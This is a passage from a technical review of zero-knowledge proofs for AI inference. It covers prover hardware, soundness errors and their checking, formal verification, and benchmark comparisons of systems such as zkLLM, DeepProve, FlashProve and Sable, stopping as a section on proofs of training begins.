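Small sumcheck rounds are also slow because each has a fixed overhead. Every round halves the data, so the last rounds compute almost nothing but still need a hash and a challenge. A lookup tree of depth 24 takes 300 rounds in all. For 4,096 tokens, Sable runs about 3,800 very small rounds per layer. Each takes 12 to 18 microseconds regardless of its size, and together they take up roughly 5% to 7% of the layer's main proving pass. Solberg's cost model, which had no term for such delays, predicted that the whole proof would take 37.7 seconds,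 but it took 92.5. For 16,384 tokens the prediction was closer, at 254 seconds compared with an actual 398.

*zkDuel* (Narang, Daftardar and Reagen, 2026) compares the same sumcheck routines written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language, and in Triton, a simpler language popular with AI developers. On an H100, the CUDA version was typically 3.5 times as fast in 32-bit fields but only 1.4 times as fast in 256-bit fields. Triton takes longer to start each routine, and this fixed delay is a larger share of the running time in small fields, where the arithmetic is quick.

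Narang and colleagues also replaced some multiplications with additions. A sumcheck prover has to evaluate a straight line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and further points, and each value differs from the last by the same amount, so the prover can add that amount instead of multiplying. With 256-bit numbers, this made the evaluation routines 1.55 to 1.75 times as fast. When Solberg made the same change in Sable, the time for the 4,096-token proof went from 97.0 to 96.6 seconds, which is within normal variation. Multiplication in a 31-bit field is already so fast that avoiding it saves little.

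The low-precision matrix products in AI models run on units called tensor cores, while the field arithmetic that Verma and colleagues studied runs on 32-bit integer units. They found that each processor block multiplied field elements at about the same speed across several generations of Nvidia cards, so newer cards were faster mainly when they had more blocks. In this test, the L40S was 1.5 times as fast as the H100, even though the H100 is the more powerful card for AI.

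Xia and colleagues dispute that integer arithmetic also limits NTTs. On an A100, NTTs used only 9% to 17% of the card's integer capacity and spent much of their time waiting for scattered data from memory. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Verma and colleagues, who designed their arithmetic tests to avoid memory accesses. Xia and colleagues did find that simple sumchecks use the integer units fully. Lookups mostly wait for threads to synchronise while the prover computes inverses.

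Extra threads also help little on ordinary processors. zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens on a 192-core machine that could run the model itself in 0.095 seconds. zkComposer was 4.83 times as fast as zkGPT on all 192 cores, but Sanjaya and colleagues measured a speedup of 2.87 on just 16. Since zkGPT gains almost nothing from the extra cores, zkComposer itself became only about 1.7 times as fast with twelve times as many cores.

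### Custom prover chips

Researchers have designed many chips that would run a particular proof system much faster than existing hardware. The review by Xia and colleagues includes NoCap, with a reported speedup of 586 times over a 32-core processor, and zkSpeed, with a reported speedup of 801 times over a processor. A reported speedup does not mean that the chip is available to buy. LegoZK is one of the few designs tested on neural networks, and its results come from a simulation.

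The November 2026 review compares twenty hardware and software designs, none of them a commercial prover chip. Nine focus on MSM or NTT, and none is built around lookups. Only three of the evaluations include a neural network, each an image-recognition network far smaller than a current language model.

Companies have announced plans for their own chips, but neither of the two reports cited here describes a finished product. Fortune (2023) reported that Fabric Cryptography had about 30 employees and that its founder expected its chip to speed up all of cryptography. Blockworks' *ZK tech startup Ingonyama secures $21M in seed funding* reported that the company put software first and treated chips as a longer-term goal.

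Custom chips take years to develop, and proof systems have changed faster than that. Xia and colleagues warn that a chip designed for one generation of proofs may be obsolete before it ships.

This risk is lower with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. One FPGA design computed a hash-based commitment up to 264 times as fast as software on a processor, mainly by reorganising the encoding to avoid scattered memory accesses. A complete proof was only 3.85 times as fast, because the rest of the proof still took time.

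### AI accelerators as provers

Another option is to run proofs on chips designed for AI. Tong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof*, tried this on Google's TPUs. Algorithms copied directly from other hardware ran about 30 times slower than expected. TPUs process data in blocks of 4 kilobytes, while these algorithms constantly move single numbers around.

Large-number arithmetic was also a poor fit for the TPU, because each carry depends on the one before. Tong and colleagues avoided carries by storing a number as its remainders modulo several small numbers. Modulo 7, 11 and 13, for example, 23 is (2, 1, 10) and 17 is (3, 6, 4). Multiplying each pair and reducing by its modulus gives (6, 6, 1), which are the remainders of 23·17 = 391. Reducing the result modulo a large prime then takes a weighted sum of the remainders. Because the weights are fixed,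 reducing many numbers at once is a matrix product, which the TPU's matrix unit can compute once the weights and remainders are split into bytes. The new reduction was up to 90 times as fast as the usual one on the same chip.

With this method, a group of eight TPUs ran NTTs up to ten times as fast as GZKP, an earlier graphics-card system, and MSMs up to 1.2 times as fast. GZKP's results come from the V100, a card from 2017, so they are weak evidence of how TPUs compare with current graphics cards. Tong and colleagues tested only these two operations, not a complete proof.

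For now, graphics cards are more practical than custom chips. AI providers already own them, and developers can reprogram them when proof systems change. But the most powerful AI card isn't necessarily the best prover. Solberg estimated from published hardware specifications that the RTX PRO 6000 does Sable's proving work at about the same rate as an H100.

An exact integer model lets a prover use some of the AI hardware. Sable's 8-bit matrix products can run on tensor cores, both when the model writes its reply and when the prover recomputes the intermediate values. But for 4,096 tokens, recomputation takes only about 9% of the proving time, and the rest of the proof makes little use of the tensor cores. A system called TensorZKP goes further by turning sumchecks and encoding into low-precision matrix products. Its reported speedup is 36-fold over ordinary graphics-card code, though this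 was not measured on a neural network. If that gain carried over to a prover like Sable, providers could prove much faster on cards they already have, and there would be less reason to build a special chip.

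## Errors in proof systems and how they are checked

A fast prover is of no use if the verifier accepts false statements. A security level such as Sable's 103 bits covers only the chance that a cheating prover succeeds through lucky challenges, and it assumes that the equations being proved are the right ones. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, notes that if a necessary equation is missing, a prover can, with probability one, establish a weaker statement than intended.

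Blockchains have had errors of this kind. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, cite a flaw in Zcash that stayed hidden for years and could have allowed counterfeiting, and an attack that took about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect. Stolen funds show up as missing from an account, but a forged proof about a neural network may leave no such trace because the verifier sees only the proof, as Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*.

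### Where errors enter

The most familiar error is a missing constraint. Suppose a circuit computes ReLU as (1 − b)·x, where the prover supplies b, which should be 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. If the developer forgets to constrain b, the prover can choose b = −1 for x = 7 and prove that ReLU(7) is 14. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem, because an honest prover never chooses that value. A constraint that is too strict is easier to notice, because it makes honest proofs fail.

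Wrap-around errors also come from missing constraints, namely limits on the size of a value. Sable needs many more of these limits than a prover with a 254-bit prime.

A program can also derive its challenges badly, like the systems that left the statement out of the hash. A 4,096-token Sable proof uses about 510,000 challenges, and the code must hash the messages that each challenge tests before deriving that challenge. Less serious mistakes only weaken the security. Sable combines the entries of each lookup, up to seven, into one number using random multipliers. Designers commonly use the powers of a single random number as the multipliers. Solberg calculates that this would have reduced the security of Sable's lookups from 103.9 to 101.3 bits, and therefore draws a separate multiplier for each entry.

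A proof system's code may differ from its paper. The equation that Qu and colleagues published for zkGPT's stacked matrix products is wrong in general, but the software may still compute the correct sum. Faulty code behind a correct paper is more dangerous, because reviewers can approve the paper while the program omits one of the checks it describes.

### Two shared assumptions

Security proofs for non-interactive systems usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal function that returns a fresh random value for each new input. In 2025, cryptographers showed that replacing this ideal function with a real hash can make some GKR-type protocols insecure, because a prover can choose a circuit for which the verifier accepts a false statement.

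The attack uses a circuit that computes the protocol's own hash. Designers can guard against it by choosing a hash too complex for the circuit to compute, or by not letting the prover choose the circuit. Using a live verifier who sends random challenges avoids the problem. A provider that must prove a standard, public architecture has less room for the attack than one that can run any program in a zkVM. Recursive proofs need more care because their circuits compute the hash by design.

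The security of hash-based commitments also depends on mixing or folding rarely turning a string that is far from every Reed–Solomon codeword into one that is close to a codeword. Mathematicians have proved that this is very unlikely for distances up to a limit called the Johnson bound. Some systems assume that it stays unlikely almost up to the largest distance the code could allow, which lets them use fewer queries.

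Under the stronger assumption, a false opening of Sable's commitment would pass each query with probability about 0.5 instead of 0.72. Sable could then use 74 queries instead of 153, which would roughly halve the opened data in a proof. But in late 2025 several papers showed that the strongest form of the assumption is false. This does not by itself let anyone forge proofs, but systems that relied on that form to choose their number of queries can no longer justify their stated security.

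Sable relies only on proven bounds. However, Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers Sable's exact combination of columns of different lengths and two folds per commitment, and had to assemble the argument from existing results. The error bound for this part is far smaller than the bound for the queries, which leaves a wide margin.

### Audits, bounties and automatic tools

Blockchain developers rely mainly on people to find errors. Kolozyan and colleagues surveyed 36 developers and 12 auditors, and most review code by hand (79% of developers and 83% of auditors). About as many use chat-based language models (85% and 83%). Companies also pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws, and these reports still include serious ones.

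Automatic constraint analysers mostly look for circuits that allow two different outputs for the same input, as in the ReLU example. The survey tested six of them on 70 real errors in circuits written in Circom, a popular circuit language. At least one tool found the error in 32 cases (46%) when given only the faulty piece of the circuit. On complete projects, the tools found only 11 of the 56 errors in code that still compiled (20%). They often crashed or ran past the ten-minute limit. No tool found any of the six errors in a circuit's basic design. The test did not measure false alarms.

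Neural network developers can make little direct use of these tools. Most of the tools read only Circom, but EZKL and ZKML produce Halo2 circuits and Sable has its own constraint system. Neural network circuits are also large, and the tools already perform poorly on whole projects.

The survey also asked which kinds of error are hard to find by hand and which ones existing tools, including language models, cover adequately.

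| Kind of error | Hard to find by hand | Adequately covered by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraints | 72% | 70% |
| Arithmetic errors | 44% | 78% |
| Circuit does not match the intended computation | 53% | 30% |
| Flaws in the proof system | 60% | 15% |
| Fiat–Shamir errors | 44% | 25% |
| Misuse of cryptographic components | 33% | 12% |
| Errors in connecting the system to others | 26% | 5% |

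The low coverage of proof-system flaws matters for specialised neural network provers such as Sable and FlashProve, whose new protocols and code need checking from the start. A developer who uses EZKL instead gets Halo2's tested proof system.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof by computer. StarkWare uses Lean alongside code review, audits and peer review. Avigad and colleagues verified S-two's constraints as well as its LogUp protocol. They showed that if a set of tables satisfies the constraints and the lookups match, then a correct run of the program exists.

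They rewrote the relevant parts of the constraint-generating code in Lean and proved the result for that version, because the finished list of equations was too long to work from and had lost the structure that explains why it is correct. Users still have to trust that the Lean version matches the program that runs, and that the cryptographic protocol correctly proves that the constraints are satisfied.

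Kolozyan and colleagues found no zkVM with a machine-checked proof covering the whole system. Most existing work proves that the constraints for processor instructions are correct, but leaves out lookup arguments, memory checks and verifiers. OpenVM's proofs, for example, assume that the lookups connecting its tables are sound. Researchers proved that the verifier for the rollup ZKsync Era matches a specification, but nobody has proved that the specification is sound.

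Reading the assumptions behind a machine-checked theorem is therefore important. The Ethereum Foundation found four explicit axioms in the Lean proofs for Succinct's zkVM SP1. Lean accepts axioms without proof, and if one of these were false, any statement could be proved.

A theorem can also be correct but too narrow. Kim studies circuits that check paths through a Merkle tree, where each hash must feed into the next. A theorem that covers only inputs an honest encoder would produce is true even if the circuit lacks the constraint linking the hashes, because honest inputs satisfy that constraint anyway. Since a cheating prover can send other inputs, Kim proves that every accepted input corresponds to a valid path, assuming the hash circuits are correct.

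Some machine-checked work on GKR could also help neural network provers. Kim lists complexitylib, a Lean library with a soundness proof for GKR on circuits of addition and multiplication gates. Kim adds a proof in Isabelle, another proof assistant, that covers Sable's prime and its extension field. Kim's bounds apply only when a live verifier supplies the challenges, so they do not resolve the Fiat–Shamir problem.

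According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, even experts often need ten times as long to formalise a proof as to write it by hand. Succinct tried formalisation on VEIL, a protocol that adds zero knowledge, because VEIL's security depended on about 30 pages of arguments that had not been peer reviewed.

AI can reduce this work. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and uses AI systems to find the proofs. Lean checks the proofs, so an AI mistake cannot make an invalid one pass. But the translation tools support only part of Rust and omit many of the low-level instructions that make zero-knowledge provers fast. They also do not cover the C++ and CUDA code in FlashProve.

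### FlashProve's two verifiers

Anthropic and its collaborators used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so FlashProve includes a faster one in C++ for everyday use. Pogorelec reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. A client could use the fast verifier routinely and also run the most important proofs through the Lean version.

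The developers caution that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are separate versions and may not match. Someone has to read the Lean statements to check that they match the paper's intended meaning, and the release includes an interactive visualiser to help. The prover is not formally verified. An error in it could expose the secret weights, for instance by reusing random numbers that should be fresh, but could not make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

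Clients also need to know exactly which statement a proof covers. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than whether each token was the model's top choice.

Song's FlashProve-Next also has some machine-checked parts, including proofs that six families of constraints express the intended relations between integers. Song lists several parts that remain unchecked, among them the link between the program that builds the circuit and the constraints in Lean, the security of the commitment's error-correcting code, and the full zero-knowledge argument. The bounds on how floating-point rounding errors spread rest on tests rather than machine-checked proofs.

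### Trying to forge Sable proofs

Solberg tests Sable on a small two-layer model by corrupting each message of a valid proof in turn. The verifier must reject every corrupted proof, as well as proofs made with the wrong weights or with sampled tokens that do not follow from the seed. Because Sable computes its challenges on the graphics card, another test confirms that the card and the host produce byte-identical proofs.

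Random corruption is unlikely to reveal a missing constraint, so Solberg also builds false witnesses that a cheating prover might use. One of them exploits wrap-around in normalisation. The verifier rejects it, but accepts the same proof once Solberg removes the relevant range check from both the prover and the verifier, which confirms that the range check stops a real attack. Another forgery targets the extra normalisation step in Qwen3 and changes every token the small model generates. It would succeed if one of Sable's equations were slightly weaker.

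These tests can find only the attacks that someone thinks to try. Solberg's pen-and-paper proof shows that no constraint can wrap around for any possible witness, but a machine-checked version of the protocol is future work.

### Removing checks safely

Extra range checks protect against errors but slow the prover down. EZKL and ZKML add a complete set of checks to each operation, even if a neighbouring operation already limits the same value. For example, if one check requires a ReLU's output to lie between 0 and 1,000 and the next layer requires the same number to lie between 0 and 500, the wider check is redundant.

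Removing one redundant check from a circuit can make another check necessary. Suppose a circuit uses arithmetic modulo 101, requires x + y = 10, and checks that both x and y lie between 0 and 10. Either range check follows from the other and the equation, so a developer can safely remove one. If both are removed, x = 50 and y = 61 satisfy the equation, because their sum is 111, which equals 10 modulo 101.

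Xue and colleagues built a tool that avoids this mistake. It records which constraints it used to derive each limit on a value, and removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply the same limit without circular reasoning. On circuits from EZKL and ZKML with up to 25.3 million constraints, the tool removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and reduced proving time by 33.4%. The largest reductions were 48.7% in constraints and 72.8% in proving time. Existing optimisers removed at most 0.4% of the constraints, because they analyse the form of the equations and not what the rest of the circuit implies.

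A circuit reduced in this way accepts exactly the same witnesses as the original. The tool therefore adds no new way to cheat, but if the original circuit lacked a necessary constraint, the smaller one lacks it too.

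## What companies and laboratories have proved on real models

Between early 2023 and late 2026, developers went from proving small test networks to proving the output of a language model with 400 billion parameters. Their published speeds are hard to compare, because a rate in tokens per second can count every token the model reads or only the tokens that the proof shows to be correct. Overhead factors also depend on the baseline software each developer chose.

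### From test networks to language models

Modulus Labs' tests in January 2023 covered only multilayer perceptrons. By 2024, EZKL could prove nanoGPT in 46 minutes, and ZKML could prove about one token of a distilled GPT-2 in an hour.

zkLLM handled much larger models. According to Solberg, it took 803 seconds on an A100 graphics card to prove a run of LLaMA-2-13B over 2,048 tokens, after a one-time weight commitment that took 986 seconds. Anchuri and colleagues later ran zkLLM's public code on Llama-2-7B. Proving took 388 seconds, checking took 2.4 seconds, and the proof was only 183 kB. They give this as the time for the entire inference, but Gailly and colleagues, who developed the competing system DeepProve, write that zkLLM covers only specific components, such as softmax. Anyone who relies on the code should therefore check that its proofs connect each step to the next.

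The blockchain company Polyhedra built zkPyTorch, a compiler that turns models written in the PyTorch library into circuits. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the zkPyTorch paper reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core but does not describe its experimental setup. At that rate, proving a 200-token reply would take more than eight hours.

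Inference Labs built JSTprove on Polyhedra's Expander prover and combined it with DSperse, its own framework for distributed proving. Shahabi describes the result as fast enough for real language models but gives no proving times. Shahabi also cites an estimate by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, that GKR can cut the overhead factor from about 100 to less than 15. The provers for large language models described below have higher overhead than that.

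According to Inference Labs' *MEDIA ROOM* page, the company's proving network, Omron, passed 281 million zkML proofs on 12 August 2025 and 283 million eight days later, a rate of almost three per second. If each proof had taken 237 seconds, EZKL's published time for nanoGPT, Omron would have needed nearly 700 machines running continuously. Most of the proofs are therefore probably for much smaller models. That summer, one of the company's co-founders spoke at a Google event about why proofs of full models were reaching practical limits.

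Academic researchers often test on GPT-2. zkGPT proved it in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor, and Qu and colleagues reported 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on the same model. Solberg points out that Qu and colleagues do not say how many tokens the zkGPT time covers, and Gailly and colleagues call zkGPT a partial proof of concept for a single token. zkAgent covers a whole transcript with one proof. Jolt Atlas proved GPT-2 on a laptop.

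In May 2026, a researcher who publishes as vimalakirti reported a proving time of 1.5 seconds per GPT-2 token, down from 3,600 seconds three years earlier. Part of the gain came from a compiler that expresses matrix products, attention and other linear operations as a single constraint. For exponentials, the system uses a lookup method whose proving time grows more slowly than the size of the table. It also proves many operations in batches and in parallel.

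### Lagrange's 12 million proofs

Lagrange Labs, which runs a network of provers for blockchains, launched DeepProve in March 2025. According to the company's *engineering updates*, its developers first proved 10-token runs of GPT-2, then 1,024-token runs on the same hardware, and later added Google's Gemma 3.

Like zkAgent, DeepProve proves that the finished text is correct instead of reproducing its token-by-token generation. Reproducing the generation would require either a circuit that grows with the square of the text's length or a computationally heavy proof of memory operations. Gailly and colleagues report proving 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. At those rates, proving a text of 1,024 tokens takes about six minutes for GPT-2 and twelve for Gemma 3. Checking the proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

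Lagrange Labs' claims about DeepProve's relative speed have varied widely. *Lagrange’s DeepProve* (2025) promised proofs up to 1,000 times faster than an unnamed baseline. By the time of the Gemma 3 announcement, the company was claiming to be 158 times faster than competing systems, and the DeepProve paper gives 20 to 60 times. The models and competitors changed, so the smaller factors don't show that DeepProve became slower, but the factors are hard to interpret without a named baseline.

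In June 2026, Lagrange Labs (2026) released DeepProve's code and announced that the system had generated more than 12 million proofs and verified more than 3 million inferences over the previous year. In the same announcement, it attributed 3.7 million verified inferences to Turing Roulette, which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance describes as an online chat game in which players guessed whether the other participant was a human or an AI. The game could therefore account for nearly all the inferences. In that case, DeepProve would have generated about three proofs per inference, which is plausible because it can split an inference into parts and prove them separately.

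The announcement does not specify which models the 12 million proofs concern, but the dates give some indication. Binance already credited the game with more than 500,000 users in a profile that apparently predates the July 2025 launch of Lagrange's token, because it describes a token distribution as a future possibility. Lagrange proved its first full language model only in August 2025. By that November, Lagrange Labs (2025) was reporting more than 11 million proofs. The total grew by only about one million over the next seven months, even though DeepProve could already handle GPT-2 and Gemma 3.

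Most of the 12 million proofs therefore probably cover smaller networks or parts of networks rather than complete replies from a language model. Lagrange's documentation also describes DeepProve as designed to scale to models with "millions of parameters". The count is better evidence that Lagrange can run a busy proving service than that it can prove large models.

### Attestable, FlashProve and Sable

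In the second half of 2026, three groups reported proofs for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Attestable, a start-up, announced its system on 11 August, together with $20 million in seed funding. It reported a speed of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters. noze reports that the company labelled its benchmarks alpha results from a single H100 card. The system was limited to 16,000 tokens and required integer matrix products. By mid-August, Attestable had published no code or proofs for outsiders to test.

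Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November, with code, a technical report and machine-checked proofs. On one H100 with 24 processor cores, it proves about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick in batches of 24 requests. A single request of 1,024 tokens takes about 59 seconds. Each request's proof is 18.78 MB. Pogorelec reports that checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

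Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token. FlashProve is about 900 times as fast for a single request and 5,700 times as fast for a batch of 24, though the two systems may have run on different hardware. Constantin does not name the earlier system, but it was probably one of the open-source zkML systems that Razzaq compares with FlashProve on the same model.

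Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, dates from about the same time as FlashProve. On one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, it proves Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds. Handling four such texts in one proof takes 253 seconds, and one text of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds. Qwen3-32B takes longer, at 122 seconds for 4,096 tokens, because it has 64 query heads in each layer instead of 40. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 85 seconds. The prover's work does not depend on the content of the text. Proving times for a Wikipedia passage and a prompt of random tokens differed by no more than half a second.

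These times exclude one-time preparation, such as committing to the weights. On a new machine, Sable also takes about 24 minutes to compile its graphics-card code. The first proof after each start is slower, taking 103 seconds instead of 92.5 for 4,096 tokens.

### The results side by side

The table gives each system's main result. A dash means the sources cited here give no figure. The zkGPT times come from tests by Sanjaya and colleagues, and zkLLM's proof size and checking time come from Anchuri and colleagues' test on the smaller Llama-2-7B. The last row shows proving time divided by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second.

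| | zkLLM | zkGPT | DeepProve | Attestable | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA-2-13B | GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters used per token | 13 billion | 124 million | 124 million | 31 billion | 16 billion of 400 billion | 32.5 billion |
| Tokens | 2,048 | 64 | — | Up to 16,000 | 24 × 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Hardware | One A100 | 192 processor cores | — | One H100 | One H100, 24 processor cores | One RTX PRO 6000 |
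| Proving time or rate | 803 s | 147.7 s | 174 tokens per minute | 53 tokens per second | 223 s (110 tokens per second) | 92.5 s (44 tokens per second) |
| Overhead factor and baseline | — | About 1,550; same machine without a proof | — | — | 72 to 94; GPU time of FP8 model in vLLM | 50; own integer software. About 90; FP8 model in SGLang |
| Proof size | 183 kB (7B model) | — | — | — | 18.78 MB per request | 134.8 MiB |
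| Checking time | 2.4 s (7B model) | — | 1 to 3.7 s | — | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one | 18.8 s on one core |
| Zero knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to the company | Yes | No |
| What the proof covers | A run over a text; accounts differ on completeness | One next token | All generated tokens | — | By default, one next token per request | All generated tokens, sampling and stopping rule |
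| Public code | Yes | — | Yes, since June 2026 | None by mid-August 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Picoseconds per parameter and token | 30.2 | 18,600 | 2,800 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

### Tokens read and tokens checked

FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens that the model reads. By default, each proof checks only the one token that follows a window of up to 1,024 tokens, so a batch of 24 requests gives 24 checked tokens in about 223 seconds, or one every nine seconds.

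A provider would have to prove 500 windows to check every token of a 500-token reply this way, which would take 21 batches, or about 78 minutes on one card. With FlashProve's optional setting, one proof can cover the whole reply, but only by the looser standard.

A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the rule for when the model stops, and random sampling from a fixed seed. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check sampling, and that a provider could cut a reply short and pass it off as complete. In Sable's tests, the model generated only the last 16 of the 4,096 tokens. But the split between prompt and reply hardly affects proving time, so a 1,000-token reply to a 3,096-token prompt should also take about 92 seconds.

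Sable works only for models with public weights, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can rerun the integer model on the same 4,096 tokens in 1.86 seconds and compare the result exactly. Rerunning the model is much faster than checking the proof, so the proof is most useful to an auditor who has no such card, or who wants evidence that others can check later without running the model.

FlashProve-Next checks only samples of the computation, so its guarantee is weaker than FlashProve's, but its proofs are much faster to verify. Its latest proofs for Qwen3-0.6B are 8 MiB. Song reports that a proof of this size takes 10 milliseconds to check, compared with 17 seconds for FlashProve.

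### How the baseline changes the overhead

The overhead of the same Sable proof depends on the baseline, and there are at least four to choose from. Solberg's own software takes 1.86 seconds to read the prompt and generate 16 tokens, so the 92.5-second proof takes 50 times as long. Reading the prompt alone takes 1.30 seconds, which gives a factor of 71. SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, takes about 1.06 seconds for the whole task with the FP8 version, a factor of about 90, and 0.46 seconds for the prompt alone, a factor of about 200.

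Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, another common serving program, running the FP8 model on eight H100s. The comparison measures GPU time, so one second on eight cards counts as eight seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as the baseline, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Song describes the baseline as the time spent reading prompts, so the closest figure for Sable is 200.

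FlashProve's overhead factor is nearly three times lower mostly because the ordinary software its prover is compared with is less efficient. The figures imply that vLLM used about twice as much GPU time per active parameter for Maverick as SGLang did for Qwen2.5-32B. The two provers take similar time per parameter and token, at 0.56 and 0.69 picoseconds.

Qwen3-30B-A3B shows this even more clearly. Sable's overhead factor at 4,096 tokens is only 17 for this model, compared with 53 for Qwen3-32B, partly because Solberg's software generates tokens five times more slowly with Qwen3-30B-A3B than with Qwen3-32B. The software handles the model's experts inefficiently when it generates one token at a time. Compared with reading the prompt alone, the factor is 41.

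Song also objects that a FlashProve proof covers an integer model rather than the one providers normally serve. The overhead relative to serving that integer model could be higher or lower than in the FP8 comparison.

### Time per parameter and token

Dividing each system's time by the number of parameters and tokens removes the largest differences between the tests. On this measure, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from hardware, because Sable's card has 3.5 times as many processor cores as zkLLM's A100 and runs them faster. Adjusting for the number of cores leaves Sable about 11 to 18 times faster. Better algorithms explain only some of that remaining gap, because zkLLM also hides the weights and Sable does not.

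FlashProve and Sable are easier to compare, since Solberg estimates that their cards do Sable's proving work at about the same rate. FlashProve achieves a similar time per parameter while providing zero knowledge. However, its texts are shorter, and attention takes up a smaller share of the work at 1,024 tokens than at 4,096. Sable's time per parameter rises from 0.48 picoseconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens to 0.75 for one text of 16,384, although both proofs cover the same number of tokens.

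Batching also reduces proving time. FlashProve takes about 3.6 picoseconds per active parameter and token for a single request, more than six times as long as for a request in a full batch. On mixture-of-experts models, batched FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster per active parameter and token than Sable, which takes 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Part of Sable's proving time goes to attention and to committing to all 30.5 billion weights, neither of which shrinks when a token uses fewer experts.

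Attestable's claimed speed works out at 0.61 picoseconds, between the FlashProve and Sable results. The claim is plausible because those two systems, which have public code, have reached similar speeds on similar hardware. The comparison does not show what Attestable's proofs cover or whether its verifier rejects false ones.

The GPT-2 results look far worse, partly because zkGPT runs on ordinary processors and uses a 254-bit field. Small models also have more non-linear work per parameter. The number of values that need rounding or a lookup grows roughly in proportion to a model's width, while the number of weights in each layer grows with the square of the width. GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries and Qwen2.5-32B's have 5,120, so GPT-2 has nearly seven times as many such values per weight. Scaling up a GPT-2 proving time by parameter count therefore overestimates how long the same prover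 would take on a larger model, if it has enough memory.

### Researchers who work in both fields

Some of the people behind these systems also work on blockchain proofs. Anthropic lists eight authors for its FlashProve announcement, including Chiesa, who also works at StarkWare, and Rahul Dalal, who is affiliated with Succinct and took part in an Anthropic fellowship programme. Four of the others are at MIT or the Swiss university EPFL, so the project drew on university research as well as on blockchain companies.

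DeepProve also has both company and university authors. Six of its ten authors work at Lagrange, and one of them, Charalampos Papamanthou, is also at Yale. Two others, Tianyi Liu and Yupeng Zhang, are at the University of Illinois. Five years earlier, before Lagrange launched DeepProve, they and Xiang Xie had published zkCNN, which applied sumcheck to neural networks.

Internships have also connected the two fields. Christodoulos Pappas, a DeepProve author from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, interned at Lagrange in 2025. Lagrange Labs lists Hadas Zeilberger as a 2024 intern. Zeilberger is the lead author of BaseFold, the commitment method that Sable uses.

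### Who pays for the proofs

At a public rental price of $2.50 per hour for the graphics card, one Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. When four such texts share a proof, each costs 4.4 cents, and a single text of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. That is between $11 and $17 per million tokens, compared with about 32 cents for running the integer model without a proof. If an H100 cost the same per hour, a full FlashProve batch would cost about $6 per million tokens, but FlashProve checks only 24 of the batch's 24,576 tokens by default.

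Clients on Lagrange's network pay a fee in proportion to the computation. The network also issues new tokens each year, equal to 4% of the supply, to the companies and individuals who run provers. Lagrange Labs states that this lets clients pay only part of the true cost. Token holders therefore bear some of the expense, because the new tokens dilute their share. Prover operators receive these tokens according to how many proofs they generate, so they have a reason to produce proofs even when few clients need them.

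Investors pay for much of the development. Lagrange Labs has raised $21.5 million from Founders Fund, 1kx and others, slightly more than Attestable's seed round. The company says it serves major US defence contractors. In November 2025 it demonstrated DeepProve in a software environment from the defence company Anduril, and it later announced that it was bringing the system to Oracle's cloud for defence and government users. In its June 2026 announcement, the company lists Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Nvidia and others as partners but gives no prices or revenue. A partnership may involve only a demonstration, so the list is weak evidence of regular paid use.

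FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic describes as intermediate progress. The uses suggested for it indicate who else might pay for such proofs. Constantin mentions outside evaluators confirming that they are testing the model a company actually serves, and customers of routing services checking that they received the model they paid for. Razzaq adds regulators checking that a provider serves only approved models, and AI companies looking for tampering on their own servers.

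These users may not need a proof of every reply. A regulator could ask for proofs of a random 1% of requests, chosen after the provider has committed to its answers. With FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times, proving that 1% would still increase the GPU time for reading prompts by 72% to 94%.

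## Proving that a model was trained as claimed

A proof of inference starts from committed weights and doesn't show how they were produced. The provider may have trained them on data it promised to exclude, or skipped part of the fine-tuning that a customer paid for. A proof of training shows that committed weights result from running a stated procedure on committed data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers training decision-tree models, writes the claim as M = Train(D), where M is the model and D is the dataset. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know an M and a D that satisfy this equation, and the proof reveals nothing about either beyond the commitments.

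### What the proof has to fix

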